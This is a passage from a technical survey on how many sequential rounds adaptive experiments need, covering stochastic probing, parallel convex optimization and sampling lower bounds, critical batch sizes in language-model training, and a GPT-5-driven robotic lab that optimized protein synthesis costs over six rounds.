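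This value does not have diminishing returns. If the experimenter holds one prize on the left side of the tree, a prize deep on the right adds nothing, because no route contains both. If the experimenter also holds another prize on that right-hand route, the deep prize raises the total from 1 to 2. The random-path argument fails for the same reason. Based on simulated results, the plan may follow the third branch of a junction when the real prize is on the seventh. With diminishing returns, the real prize would still keep its share of the value, but here it adds nothing to a plan whose remaining probes are all below the third branch.

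With *L* levels and *L* branches per junction, the gap grows in proportion to *L*, while the number of elements *n* grows roughly as *L*^*L*. The gap is therefore of order log *n*/log log *n*. The value in this example is the largest of many sums, one for each route. Gupta and colleagues proved that with *W* sums the gap is at most of order log *W*, and conjectured that the gap is at most a power of log *n*, however many sums there are.

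Patton, Russo and Singla (2023), in *Submodular Norms with Applications To Online Facility Location and Stochastic Probing*, extended the conjecture to all *monotone norms*. These are maxima of weighted sums in which each element can have any nonnegative value instead of just being active or inactive. They proved a gap of at most order log *n* for *symmetric* norms, such as the sum of the ten largest values, which depend on the values found but not on which elements have them. Li, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing with Subadditive Functions*, then proved the full conjecture. Their bound on the gap is of order log *n* when every element is worth 0 or 1. For general values, the simplest method sorts the elements into about log *n* groups of similar size and plans for only one group, which loses another factor of log *n*.

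Rubinstein and Singla showed in 2026 that this second factor is almost unavoidable. They joined *L* trees end to end, with *L*² branches at each junction and a 2/*L*² chance of a prize on each branch. Each tree has *L*² times as many levels as the one before and prizes worth 1/*L*² as much, so a route with a prize on every branch is worth 1 in every tree. With *L* = 10, the adaptive plan earns about 0.87 in each tree, or 8.7 in total. A fixed plan earns 0.02 per tree on its chosen route, or 0.2 in total.

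The trees have far more branches than there are elements, so each element must appear in many places, which lets a fixed plan also earn something on routes it did not choose. To limit this, Rubinstein and Singla distribute the elements like symbols in an *error-correcting code*, a set of messages in which any two differ in most positions. After another route leaves the chosen one within a tree, it meets probed elements on at most a tenth of that tree's levels, and on at most a hundredth of the levels in each later tree. The fixed plan's total therefore stays below 0.4, less than a twentieth of the adaptive plan's. In general, the gap is of order *L*², or (log *n*/log log *n*)².

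For *L* = 10, the construction in the proof needs more than 10²⁰⁰ elements, and the adaptive plan takes more than 10²⁰ rounds. The simple ten-level tree has only about 11 billion elements, and ten rounds on it already give a gap of more than three.

The adaptive plan benefits from settling the most valuable choices first, which Rubinstein and Singla call the "big-decisions-first" principle. Order also matters when items arrive one by one and the experimenter must accept or reject each immediately. *Tight Bounds for Downward-Closed Prophet and Secretary Problems* (Zhang, 2026) compares such an experimenter with someone who knows all the values in advance. If the experimenter knows the probabilities and can choose the order, the largest ratio between their results grows as log *n*/log log *n*. It grows as log *n* when the order is random and as log² *n*/log log *n* when the order is the worst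 possible.

### Reaching a full target in *r* rounds

Adaptivity matters much more when the experimenter must reach a fixed target with as few probes as possible. Suppose a city has 1,000 districts, and one large sensor will cover all but one randomly chosen district. There are also 1,000 small sensors, one for each district. An adaptive engineer installs the large sensor, sees which district is missing and installs the right small one, using two sensors in total. A fixed list that starts with the large sensor needs an average of about 501 installations to cover the whole city, roughly 250 times as many. Yet its first two installations cover at least 999 districts, so if both plans stop at two sensors, the fixed list loses at most 0.1% of the coverage.

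This problem is called *stochastic submodular cover*. Each item turns out to cover one of several possible things, and the goal is to reach the maximum value, *Q*, of an integer-valued submodular function. In *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*, Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018) studied the range between one round and full adaptivity. They proved that for some problems, any *r*-round plan uses at least on the order of *Q*^(1/*r*)/*r*³ times as many items as the best adaptive plan. The best plan for those problems needs only *r* + 1 rounds, so allowing one more round would eliminate the loss.

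*The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2021) gives a method for *r* rounds that costs at most on the order of *Q*^(1/*r*) × log *Q* times as much as the best adaptive plan. Each round begins by ranking the remaining items. The next item in the ranking is the one expected to close the largest share of the remaining gap per unit of cost, averaged over the possible results of the items above it. The experimenter works down the list until the gap has shrunk by a factor of *Q*^(1/*r*), then makes a new list. With a target *Q* of 1,000 and three rounds, the gap falls from 1,000 to 100, then to 10, then to zero. For the same target, the factor *Q*^(1/*r*) is 1,000 for one round, 32 for two, 10 for three and 4 for five. About log *Q*/log log *Q* rounds are necessary and sufficient to bring the cost within a power of log *Q* of the adaptive minimum.

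A round here is an ordered list, and the experimenter reads results along the way and can stop partway through. If a round's items must all run at once, a plan that has to succeed every time may need to include every remaining item in its last batch. In the city example, a single batch would need 1,000 sensors. Ghuge and colleagues therefore allow batched plans a small chance of failure. Their conversion keeps the number of rounds at *r* but multiplies the cost limit by *r* divided by the permitted chance of failure, which is 60 for three rounds and a 5% chance. Alternatively, increasing the number of rounds by a constant factor limits the increase in cost to a constant factor, with a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially as *r* grows.

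### Tests that share a hidden cause

So far the results of different probes have been independent, but in medical diagnosis they all depend on the same unknown disease. Ghuge and colleagues also analysed this case and found that, with *s* possible scenarios, the loss from using only *r* rounds grows as *s*^(1/*r*), up to logarithmic factors and powers of *r*. They proved that this loss is unavoidable for some problems.

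The hard problem resembles pointer chasing. Suppose a machine has 1,024 modules with 1,024 parts each, and one part is faulty. Ten yes-or-no tests identify the faulty module, and ten tests specific to that module identify the part, which the technician then inspects. This plan takes three rounds and 21 tests, counting the inspection. With two rounds, the technician can identify the module and then inspect its parts one by one, which takes about 523 tests on average. With one round, the technician has to inspect parts in an arbitrary order, which takes about 524,000 tests on average.

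Real problems may be easier than the worst case. Ghuge and colleagues tested their method for independent items on covering problems with about 1,200 items, built from real datasets. Costs fell sharply in the first few rounds, and six or seven rounds were nearly as good as full adaptivity. For diagnosis, about six rounds were enough on both real data with about 400 scenarios and synthetic data with 10,000. With 10,000 scenarios, *s*^(1/6) is 4.6, so the worst-case formula would allow a much larger loss. The costs were typically within 50% of a lower bound that applies to any plan. However, each round in their main model is a list that can be stopped early, so a laboratory that runs each round as a single batch could need more tests or more rounds than these results suggest.

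## Minimizing a function with many gradient queries at once

An experimenter who tunes thousands of settings makes faster progress if each result also shows whether to raise or lower each one. The *gradient* of a function at a point is the list of its slopes there, one for each variable. A *first-order query* returns both the function's value and its gradient at a point. For many functions, including the error of a neural network, a program can calculate the gradient with little computation.

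A function is *convex* if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, and each gradient rules out every point on its uphill side as the minimum. Convex functions therefore have no counterpart to the isolated narrow peak that makes some functions so hard for Bayesian optimization. With few variables, a large batch of queries spread over the whole region locates the minimum in a few rounds, but with many variables such a batch can be hardly better than a single query.

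### One query per round

In the standard problem, the experimenter minimizes a convex function of *d* variables over a ball of radius 1, and the function never changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. The function may be *non-smooth*, meaning it has kinks where the slope jumps.

*Gradient descent* starts at the centre of the ball and repeatedly takes a short step against the gradient. Suppose the current value is more than ε above the minimum value and the step is ε times the gradient. Because the function is convex, the step reduces the squared distance to the minimum point by at least 2ε², minus at most ε² for overshooting. The squared distance is at most 1 at the start, so it can fall by ε² at most 1/ε² times. After *r* steps, the best value so far is therefore within about 1/√*r* of the minimum value. Reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 10,000 steps, regardless of the number of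 variables.

No method with one query per round does much better until the number of queries approaches *d*. Beyond that, *cutting-plane* methods need fewer queries, about *d* × log(1/ε). They use each gradient to cut away part of the region that could contain the minimum.

### A minimum hidden in random directions

The proof that gradient descent is optimal uses a function built from *N* random, mutually perpendicular directions *v*₁, ..., *v*_*N*. Its value at a point *x* is the largest of the *N* products *v*_*i* · *x*, which measure how far *x* lies in each direction. Moving 1/√*N* from the centre against every direction gives the lowest value, −1/√*N*, or −0.1 for 100 directions. If a point is not moved against even one of the directions, its value is at least 0, no better than at the centre. Each gradient reveals only the direction with the largest product at that point, so finding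 them all takes about *N* rounds with one query per round.

A single large batch would solve this version easily. At a random point, each direction is equally likely to have the largest product, so about 520 random points reveal all 100 directions on average. To prevent this, the parallel version subtracts a growing offset, so that the function becomes the maximum of *v*_*i* · *x* − *i*γ. The argument then runs as follows:

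1. Suppose that the experimenter has found the first *i* − 1 directions. The others are still random, and the experimenter must choose the next batch without knowing them.
2. In *d* dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any point chosen without knowing it. The product is typically about 1/√*d*, and even the largest product over polynomially many queries is only about √(log *d*) times that, up to a constant.
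3. If γ is twice this largest product, term *i* is at least as large as every later term at every point in the batch. The results can therefore reveal direction *i* but nothing about the later ones.
4. After *N* − 1 rounds, the last direction is still unknown, so the value at any point the experimenter can name is almost certainly at least −(*N* + 1)γ. The minimum is −1/√*N* or lower.

With a trillion variables, a trillion queries per round and 900 hidden directions, a typical product is 0.000001. The chance that any product with a still unknown direction exceeds 0.00001, over all the rounds, is less than one in 100,000. With γ at 0.00002, the error after 899 rounds is at least 1/30 − 901 × 0.00002, or about 0.015. Gradient descent guarantees an error of at most 0.033 in the same number of rounds with one query in each. So a trillion times as many queries can at best cut the guaranteed error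 by about half.

### How many rounds the bounds cover

The proof works only while the offsets are small compared with the depth of the minimum, which requires *N*γ to stay below 1/√*N*. Since γ is about 1/√*d*, *N* can be at most about *d*^(1/3), ignoring logarithms.

Arkadi Nemirovski introduced the parallel problem and this construction in 1994, in *On Parallel Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*. For functions on a cube, a sequential method needs about *d* × ln(1/ε) queries, and he proved that a method making *K* queries per round still needs at least on the order of (*d*/ln(2*Kd*))^(1/3) × ln(1/ε) rounds. This bound holds in any dimension above a fixed constant, but it is far below the sequential number. For a million variables and a million queries per round, the factor multiplying ln(1/ε) is about 33 instead of a million, ignoring constants.

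Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, found a similar construction before they knew of Nemirovski's. They proved the bound for ordinary Euclidean distance, using hidden blocks of plus and minus signs in place of directions. For functions on a box that just fits inside the unit ball, the error after *r* rounds is at least about 1/√(*r* + 1), for *r* up to about *d*^(1/3)/log *d*. This bound almost exactly matches the error of gradient descent. The result also covers experiments that return only values, because an experimenter can estimate a gradient from the values at *d* + 1 neighbouring points in the same round.

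Parallel queries help little even when the function is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually. For such functions, the best sequential methods reach an error of ε in about 1/√ε steps, or 10 steps for an error of 0.01. Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018) showed in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* that polynomially many queries per round can reduce this number by at most a factor of order log *d*. They proved similar bounds for many other ways of measuring distance, provided that *d* is at least some fixed power of 1/ε. Only a batch that grows exponentially with *d* could beat these bounds, by covering the whole region with a fine grid.

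A bound that holds only up to about *d*^(1/3) rounds leaves out many problems of practical size. Covering 10,000 rounds, enough for gradient descent to reach an error of 0.01, requires about 10¹² variables. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extended the range to about √*d* rounds, which lowers the requirement to 10⁸ variables, again ignoring logarithms.

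Bubeck and colleagues wanted to make queries far from the centre uninformative. The product of a point with an unknown direction is proportional to the point's distance from the centre, so if only points within a small distance δ mattered, the offsets could shrink by the factor δ. They therefore take the maximum of Nemirovski's function and a second function, the *wall*. Beyond distance δ, the wall is higher than the terms with unknown directions at almost every point, and its value and gradient there give almost no information about those directions. The wall has to dip near the true minimum, and because it is convex, this limits how close to the centre it can begin. The smallest possible δ is about *d*^(−1/4), which allows *N* to reach √*d*. For a trillion variables, √*d* is a million, but with the theorem's explicit constants and a trillion queries per round, the result covers only about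 1,500 rounds.

The latest extension, *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in $\ell_p$ Geometries* (Nie, Shyam and Bullins, 2026), adapts the wall to distances that raise each coordinate to the power *p* instead of squaring it. It shows that the number of rounds is at least of order ε^(−*p*) or *d*^(*p*/(3*p* − 2)), whichever is smaller. For *p* = 4, *d* = 1,000,000 variables and an error of ε = 0.01, this bound gives about 250 rounds, while the earlier bound of Diakonikolas and Guzmán gives about 5 on the same region.

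### When parallel queries do help

With two variables, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about 31,000 points in the unit disc. One of them is always close enough to the minimum to keep the error within 0.01, so a single round of queries is enough. With ten variables, a grid with the same spacing has more than 10²⁰ points in the unit ball.

A few more rounds help in this low-dimensional range, even when the results are noisy. Duchi, Ruan and Yun (2018), in *Minimax Bounds on Stochastic Batched Convex Optimization*, considered *n* noisy queries in each round. Their method nearly matches the accuracy of a fully sequential one after on the order of *d* × log log *n* rounds, where *d* is the number of variables. With fewer rounds, the accuracy may worsen exponentially as *d* increases. A bandit experiment needs log log *n* rounds to keep regret low, and here that number has to be multiplied by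 *d*.

Parallel queries also help when the required accuracy is so high that gradient descent would take more than about √*d* rounds. Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright showed in 2012 how to use them to smooth the function by replacing its value at each point with its average over a random cloud of nearby points, with a spread of ρ in each variable. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, so a batch of queries at random points in the cloud can estimate it in one round.

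Averaging raises the function by at most ρ√*d*, and the gradient of the averaged function changes by at most 1/ρ per unit of distance. Accelerated gradient descent, which builds up momentum from step to step, minimizes this function in about 1/√(ρε) steps. Setting ρ to ε/√*d* keeps the error from averaging to at most ε and gives *d*^(1/4)/ε rounds. This is fewer than 1/ε² when 1/ε² exceeds √*d*, the point up to which the lower bound of Bubeck and colleagues holds.

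Bubeck and colleagues also found a faster method, which uses the random points to learn about the averaged function's shape beyond its gradient. It takes about *d*^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds. The table compares the methods for a million variables, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Error | Gradient descent | Averaging with momentum | Bubeck and colleagues | Cutting planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 320 | 460 | 1,000,000 |
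| 0.01 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 2,200 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 320,000 | 46,000 | 1,000,000 |

For an error of 0.001, the method of Bubeck and colleagues needs about 10¹⁶ queries. Jambulapati, Sidford and Tian (2024), in *Closing the Computational-Query Depth Gap in Parallel Stochastic Convex Optimization*, report that a method from 2023 takes as few rounds with only about a million queries, the same total as gradient descent. Ignoring logarithmic factors, making 100 queries per round cuts the number of rounds by a factor of 100. The 2023 method's calculations between queries formed a longer sequential chain than the queries themselves, and Jambulapati and colleagues removed this extra delay. But their bound on the number of rounds includes a factor of log^(13/3)(*d*/ε), which is about 500,000 in this example, so the theorem guarantees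 a saving only at much larger scales.

Bubeck and colleagues conjecture that *d*^(1/3)/ε^(2/3) rounds is the best possible in this range. The proven lower bound is still only about √*d* rounds, or 1,000 for a million variables.

### Functions that are not quite convex

The number of variables matters just as much for *weakly convex* functions, which become convex when one adds a large enough multiple of the squared distance from the origin. They can have several local minima, so the usual goal is to find a point close to one where the slope is at most ε.

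*Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (Liu, 2026) proved that in high enough dimension this takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds, even with polynomially many queries in each. Gradient descent needs the same number with one query per round, if the function's steepness, its negative curvature and the height of the starting point above the minimum are all about 1. The hard function again reveals its variables in a fixed order, in about 1/ε⁴ groups, and a round almost never yields information about more than one new group.

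With one variable, a deterministic method needs about 1 + log(1/ε²)/log(*P* + 1) rounds of *P* queries. For a slope of 0.01, that is about 14 rounds of one query or 3 rounds of 99, compared with 100 million rounds in high dimension. Liu's method uses only function values and narrows an interval much like a search of an ordered list, but with many variables there is no such order.

### Drawing random samples

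Statisticians often need a random point from a distribution rather than its most likely point. If the probability density is proportional to e^(−*V*(*x*)), a query can return the value and gradient of *V*. The distribution is *strongly log-concave* if the curvature of *V* is at least some positive constant in every direction. The *condition number* κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

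For a fixed condition number and accuracy, an algorithm by Zhou and Sugiyama samples from these distributions in few rounds, on the order of log *d*, with about *d* × log *d* queries in each. Dogariu (2026) proved in *Sharp Lower Bounds for Parallel Log-Concave Sampling* that any method with polynomially many queries per round needs at least on the order of log *d* rounds, even if the experimenter knows the most likely point in advance.

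The hard distributions consist of blocks of variables linked by hidden rotations. A query not aligned with one rotation reveals almost nothing about the next. Each block must be a constant factor smaller than the previous one to keep the curvature within its limits, so only about log *d* blocks fit, much as with the layered sets in submodular maximization.

For normal distributions centred at zero, Dogariu worked out how the number of queries needed per round grows as the number of rounds falls. The gradient of *V* for these distributions is a fixed matrix times *x*, so one round of *d* queries, one along each axis, reveals the whole matrix. Two queries per round are enough if the sampler has slightly more than ln *d*/(4 × ln((√κ + 1)/(√κ − 1))) rounds. For a million variables and a condition number of 100, this threshold is about 17 rounds. Below that, each round removed multiplies the queries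 needed per round by about 2.2, so a sampler with nine rounds needs about 700 queries in each, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Image generators based on *diffusion* solve a harder sampling problem. They start from random noise and remove it step by step. Each step uses a learned function, the *score*, which estimates the gradient of the log probability density at a given noise level. Training makes the score accurate on average over typical noisy images, but the score may be badly wrong at unusual points.

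Kou and Wang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel Diffusion Sampling*, used this weakness to prove much higher lower bounds. They constructed scores that give no useful information about later blocks of variables unless the earlier blocks look like genuine samples. These scores still meet the accuracy requirement because genuine samples usually pass every such check. With polynomially many queries per round, sampling takes at least about *d*^(1/3) rounds, ignoring logarithms, for some mixtures of normal distributions with nearly equal spread in every direction. For some boxes whose side lengths differ enormously, it takes on the order of *d* rounds.

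Several parallel samplers are faster, but their guarantees assume more, such as a score that changes smoothly or is accurate at every point. Kou and Wang's bounds show that average accuracy alone is not enough for such guarantees. The score in a real image model may not be as badly behaved as the ones they constructed.

A generator of text or other strings can fill in several missing positions in one round, but it chooses each independently of the others in that round. Suppose it generates four-bit strings with exactly two ones, filling in two positions at a time. The first two bits differ half the time. The last two must then differ as well, but half the time they match, so a quarter of the strings are invalid. *KL Before and After Mixing* (Wu, 2026) studies strings of *n* bits with equal numbers of zeros and ones. If each fixed order of filling positions has to be accurate on average, generating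 these strings takes on the order of (log *n*)² rounds. If the generator picks a new random order for every string and only the overall distribution of strings matters, log log *n* rounds are enough.

### Larger batches in neural-network training

Training a neural network means minimizing its *loss*, a measure of error averaged over a huge number of examples. At each step, the program computes the gradient for each example in a batch of *B* and uses the average to adjust the network. A step is therefore one round of *B* queries, all at the same point. Averaging their results reduces noise, but the program doesn't explore other parts of the function in that round.

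McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) worked out how much a larger batch helps in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. The variance of a gradient averaged over *B* examples is proportional to 1/*B*, and a more accurate gradient permits a longer step. If the loss is roughly quadratic near the current point, the best step achieves a fraction 1/(1 + *B*₀/*B*) of the progress that an exact gradient would allow. Here *B*₀ is the *noise scale*, which is large when the gradients of individual examples differ a lot compared with the size of their average. Doubling the batch almost doubles progress per step when *B* is much smaller than *B*₀, but adds almost nothing when *B* is much larger.

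If *B*₀ stayed constant, a run would need *S* = *S*min × (1 + *B*₀/*B*) steps, where *S*min is the number with exact gradients. It would process *E* = *BS* = *E*min × (1 + *B*/*B*₀) examples, where *E*min = *B*₀ × *S*min is the minimum. Multiplying the two excesses gives the relation

(*S*/*S*min − 1) × (*E*/*E*min − 1) = 1.

The ratio *E*min/*S*min is the *critical batch size*. A run at this size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

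| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

A run therefore has to process eleven times the minimum number of examples to finish within 10% of the minimum number of steps. Getting within 1% takes nine times as many examples as that and saves only about 8% of the steps.

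McCandlish and colleagues tested the relation on eight tasks. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of images in a standard recognition task to millions of time steps for a program that played the video game Dota 2. The critical size also depends on the method. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) found much larger critical batch sizes for Adam and K-FAC, two methods that rescale the gradient before each step, than for plain gradient descent. Sohl-Dickstein, Frostig, Dahl and others at Google Brain found that the effect of batch size on the number of steps varied enormously between networks and datasets.

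### Measurements on language models

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical size directly instead of inferring it from noise. They took saved copies of two language models, OLMo 1B and 7B, from various points in training and trained each copy for another 2 billion *tokens* (word fragments) at several batch sizes. They defined the critical size as the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. For both models, it was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

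This pattern suggests starting with small batches and enlarging them. When Merrill and colleagues retrained the 1B model this way, doubling the batch size twice, it reached a slightly lower loss than the original in 43% fewer steps. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the same branching method and treats the noise scale only as a rough guide to where larger batches stop helping.

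The critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data, not on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted formula in which a run on *D* tokens has a batch size of 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens. For a billion tokens, this gives batches of about 390,000 tokens and 2,600 steps. For 100 billion, it gives batches of 3.4 million tokens and about 30,000 steps. A hundredfold increase in data therefore increases the number of sequential steps only about 11-fold, if there is enough hardware to process the larger batches.

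*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) provides a rough check of the formula, which gives a batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for a training run of 10.4 billion tokens. In runs of that length, the lowest achievable loss differed by less than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and the difference stayed within 0.004 with batches of 2 million. Increasing the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens reduced the number of steps from about 40,000 to 5,000, with the same amount of data and almost the same loss.

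Other recent results challenge the 2018 relation itself, which implies that smaller batches always need less data. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters at a *learning rate*, or step size, that stayed constant after a short warm-up, as many developers now do for most of a training run. Small batches needed less data than larger ones to reach a high loss, but more to reach a low loss. Each target loss had a batch size that minimized the data needed, and a smaller size below which the model never reached the target.

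One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues used the same learning rate for every batch size, so the noise from a small batch keeps the loss from settling. The derivation by McCandlish and colleagues assumes the best step size for each batch. Zhou and colleagues also raised the batch size from 2 million to 6 million tokens during training, and got a lower loss than with a constant 4 million. But over the four stages of equal length, this schedule takes about 12% more steps than the constant batch size.

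*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a formula for the loss that also allows the best batch size to be larger than one. Beyond the critical batch size, the number of steps again falls much more slowly than the batch grows, so a developer who uses the largest batch the hardware can handle may waste data.

The worst-case theorems do not predict these numbers. They assume exact gradients, and for the hardest functions one such query per round is nearly as good as polynomially many. In language-model training, a batch of millions of tokens produces a single, more accurate gradient, so even a very large batch may correspond to only one query in the theorems. As Diakonikolas and Guzmán point out, parallel computing is very useful for computing the gradient at one point, but their bounds concern querying many points at once.

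Real losses also differ from the hard functions. They are not convex, but their useful directions need not appear one at a time, and one gradient step can improve millions of parameters together. The minimum number of steps in the 2018 relation therefore depends on the network, dataset and training method. A better method could lower it, just as switching from plain gradient descent to Adam raised the useful batch size. The theorems rule out such improvements only for a method that has to work on every function in the class, including the hard ones.

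## An automated laboratory that worked in six rounds

A laboratory has to wait for reactions to finish before it can take its next step, while a program that trains a neural network only has to wait for a gradient. Between rounds, the laboratory's staff can also change the materials, the instruments or even the question. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a laboratory search that took six rounds. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed the experiments, and a robotic laboratory in Boston, owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, ran them.

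### Protein at the lowest cost per gram

*Cell-free protein synthesis* makes a protein without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria to obtain a liquid called *lysate*, which still contains the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with building blocks, salts and energy sources. The best amount of each ingredient depends on the amounts of the others. Testing every combination of 20 ingredients at three levels each would take about 3.5 billion mixtures.

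The team chose a green fluorescent protein because its glow shows how much of it a mixture has made. The *titer* is that amount in grams per litre, and the cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by its titer. The best earlier recipe, from Olsen and colleagues, cost $1,676 per litre and had a titer of about 2.4 grams per litre, so the protein cost $698 per gram. GPT-5's best recipe cost $422 per gram, 40% less. Its titer was 3.04 grams per litre, so a litre cost about $1,283. The higher titer and the cheaper litre contributed about equally to the saving.

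Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The new protocol normally fixed the amounts of both for every mixture, at lower levels than Olsen and colleagues had used (25% lysate by volume instead of 30%, for example). Most of the saving per litre therefore came from amounts that GPT-5 did not vary. Its search affected the yield and the cost of the other ingredients.

GPT-5 designed whole plates of 384 wells, each holding 20 microlitres. A plate had 78 different mixtures with four copies of each, and the other 72 wells held controls and samples of purified protein for converting brightness into grams. Software rejected any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the titers in a data file, wrote notes on the results and designed the next plates.

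### Six steps and three different totals

Smith and colleagues number the rounds from Step 0 to Step 5.

| Step | Plates | Unique mixtures | Result compared with earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Lower cost per litre, similar titer |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Lower cost per litre, higher titer |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Large improvement in both |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Lower cost per litre, higher titer |
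| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Similar cost per litre, much higher titer |
| Sum | 480 | 28,008 | |

The best cost per gram fell at every step, but Smith and colleagues show these costs only on a chart, without listing the values. The chart covers the 384-well plates, so it does not lead down to $422, which comes from a later test that staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. Yields are much higher in tubes, where more oxygen probably reaches the mixture. The $422 recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre on a 384-well plate, which works out at about $4,400 per gram. Of the six top recipes that Smith and colleagues list, it had the lowest yield on these plates and the lowest cost in tubes. The rounds therefore ranked mixtures under conditions quite different from those of the final comparison.

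The published counts do not agree. The six steps add up to 480 plates, as the paper says, but to 28,008 unique mixtures, 1,519 fewer than its stated total of 29,527. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, and Smith and colleagues use similar figures in their discussion. The extra 100 plates would have held about 65 mixtures each, close to the average in Steps 3 to 5, so they may be real plates from outside the six steps. Neither document explains the difference.

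### What changed between the steps

GPT-5 had no data when it designed Step 0, and from Step 1 on it had the results of earlier plates. Several other things also changed over the six rounds.

| Change | When | Did it depend on earlier results? |
|---|---|---|
| Titers of earlier mixtures | From Step 1 | Yes |
| Stock solutions that the robots could dispense more evenly | Step 0 | Yes |
| New ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for | Steps 2 and 3 | Partly |
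| Better lysate and a new DNA template | Before Step 3 | Not necessarily |
| Internet access and data-analysis tools | Step 3 | No |
| The paper by Olsen and colleagues | Step 3 | No |

Fixing the stock solutions improved precision as much as a far larger batch would have. GPT-5 noted early on that copies of the same mixture gave very different titers, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. Staff diluted some solutions and changed others that were forming solid particles, and the median spread fell to 17%. With four copies of each mixture, that reduces the uncertainty of the mixture's average from about 20% to 8.5%. Getting the same precision from the old solutions would have taken about 22 copies of each mixture, so a plate would have had room for 14 mixtures instead of 78.

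The new ingredients came from GPT-5's notes, which contained so many suggestions that the team asked the model to rank them. Staff bought the ones they could find on the market. GPT-5 used them sparingly in Step 2 and more in Step 3.

Step 3 brought the largest improvement, but it also changed the most things at once. Besides the tools and the paper, GPT-5 received fuller records of each plate, including dispensing errors and actual incubation times. Its mixtures also benefited from the new lysate and DNA. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) quotes Michael Jewett, who led the team behind the earlier recipe, calling the new one "broadly similar" to it. Jewett also said it was hard to know how much the published work had helped. However, GPT-5 had proposed one of that recipe's main savings before it received the paper: replacing nucleoside triphosphates,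 the costly building blocks of RNA, with cheaper monophosphates.

### Would one large round have done as well?

We cannot answer this from the study, because the team never ran 480 plates in one round for comparison. Step 0 comes closest, but it had only 146 plates, used the old lysate and DNA and a shorter list of ingredients, and at first had much noisier measurements. The difference between its best mixture and Step 5's combines the effects of all these changes with the effect of learning from results.

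Part of the improvement could also be luck, since every step is another chance to find a good mixture. If Step 1's mixtures had been no better on average than Step 0's, the best of all 9,158 would have come from Step 1 only 18% of the time. The lower cost in Step 1 is some evidence that GPT-5 learned from the data, although the repaired solutions may have contributed. The same calculation gives weaker evidence of learning in the last three steps. Without learning, the lowest cost would still have fallen in both Step 4 and Step 5 about 29% of the time, because those steps tested so many mixtures.

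A fair test would compare 480 plates designed at once with 480 designed over six rounds, using the final lysate, DNA, ingredients and tools throughout. It would also need a simpler method for comparison, such as random sampling or batch Bayesian optimization. Olsen and colleagues' study is a poor substitute because it covered only 1,231 mixtures.

### Twenty hours of incubation, six months of work

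The reactions usually took 20 hours, so six incubations in a row would take five days. The six rounds took six months, so incubation accounted for less than 3% of the total. Rounds 3 to 5 were faster, at about 20 days each, but incubation was still only about 4% of that time. Some plates spent just 6 hours in a shaking incubator, and using that method throughout would have saved at most three and a half days.

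Smith and colleagues do not break down the remaining time, but they describe much of the work that had to fit into it. Staff grew bacteria for new lysate, ordered DNA from an outside supplier, bought ingredients, tested stock solutions by hand, and loaded and unloaded the robots. Other users also needed the laboratory, and at busy times plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

Incubating 480 plates one after another would take 400 days, so the laboratory must have run many at the same time. But spread evenly over six months, 480 plates come to fewer than three a day. The chemistry would therefore have allowed a hundred or more small rounds with the same number of plates, instead of six large ones, if preparation could have kept pace.

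Repairs can also take time between experiments. According to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the line stops. The robots cannot always restart it, so a student gets an alert at night and tries to fix the problem remotely. Checking the results can take longer still. *Nature* corrected the A-Lab's 2023 paper, which reported dozens of new materials, after outside researchers questioned whether they were new.

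### Rounds that narrow and rounds that reveal

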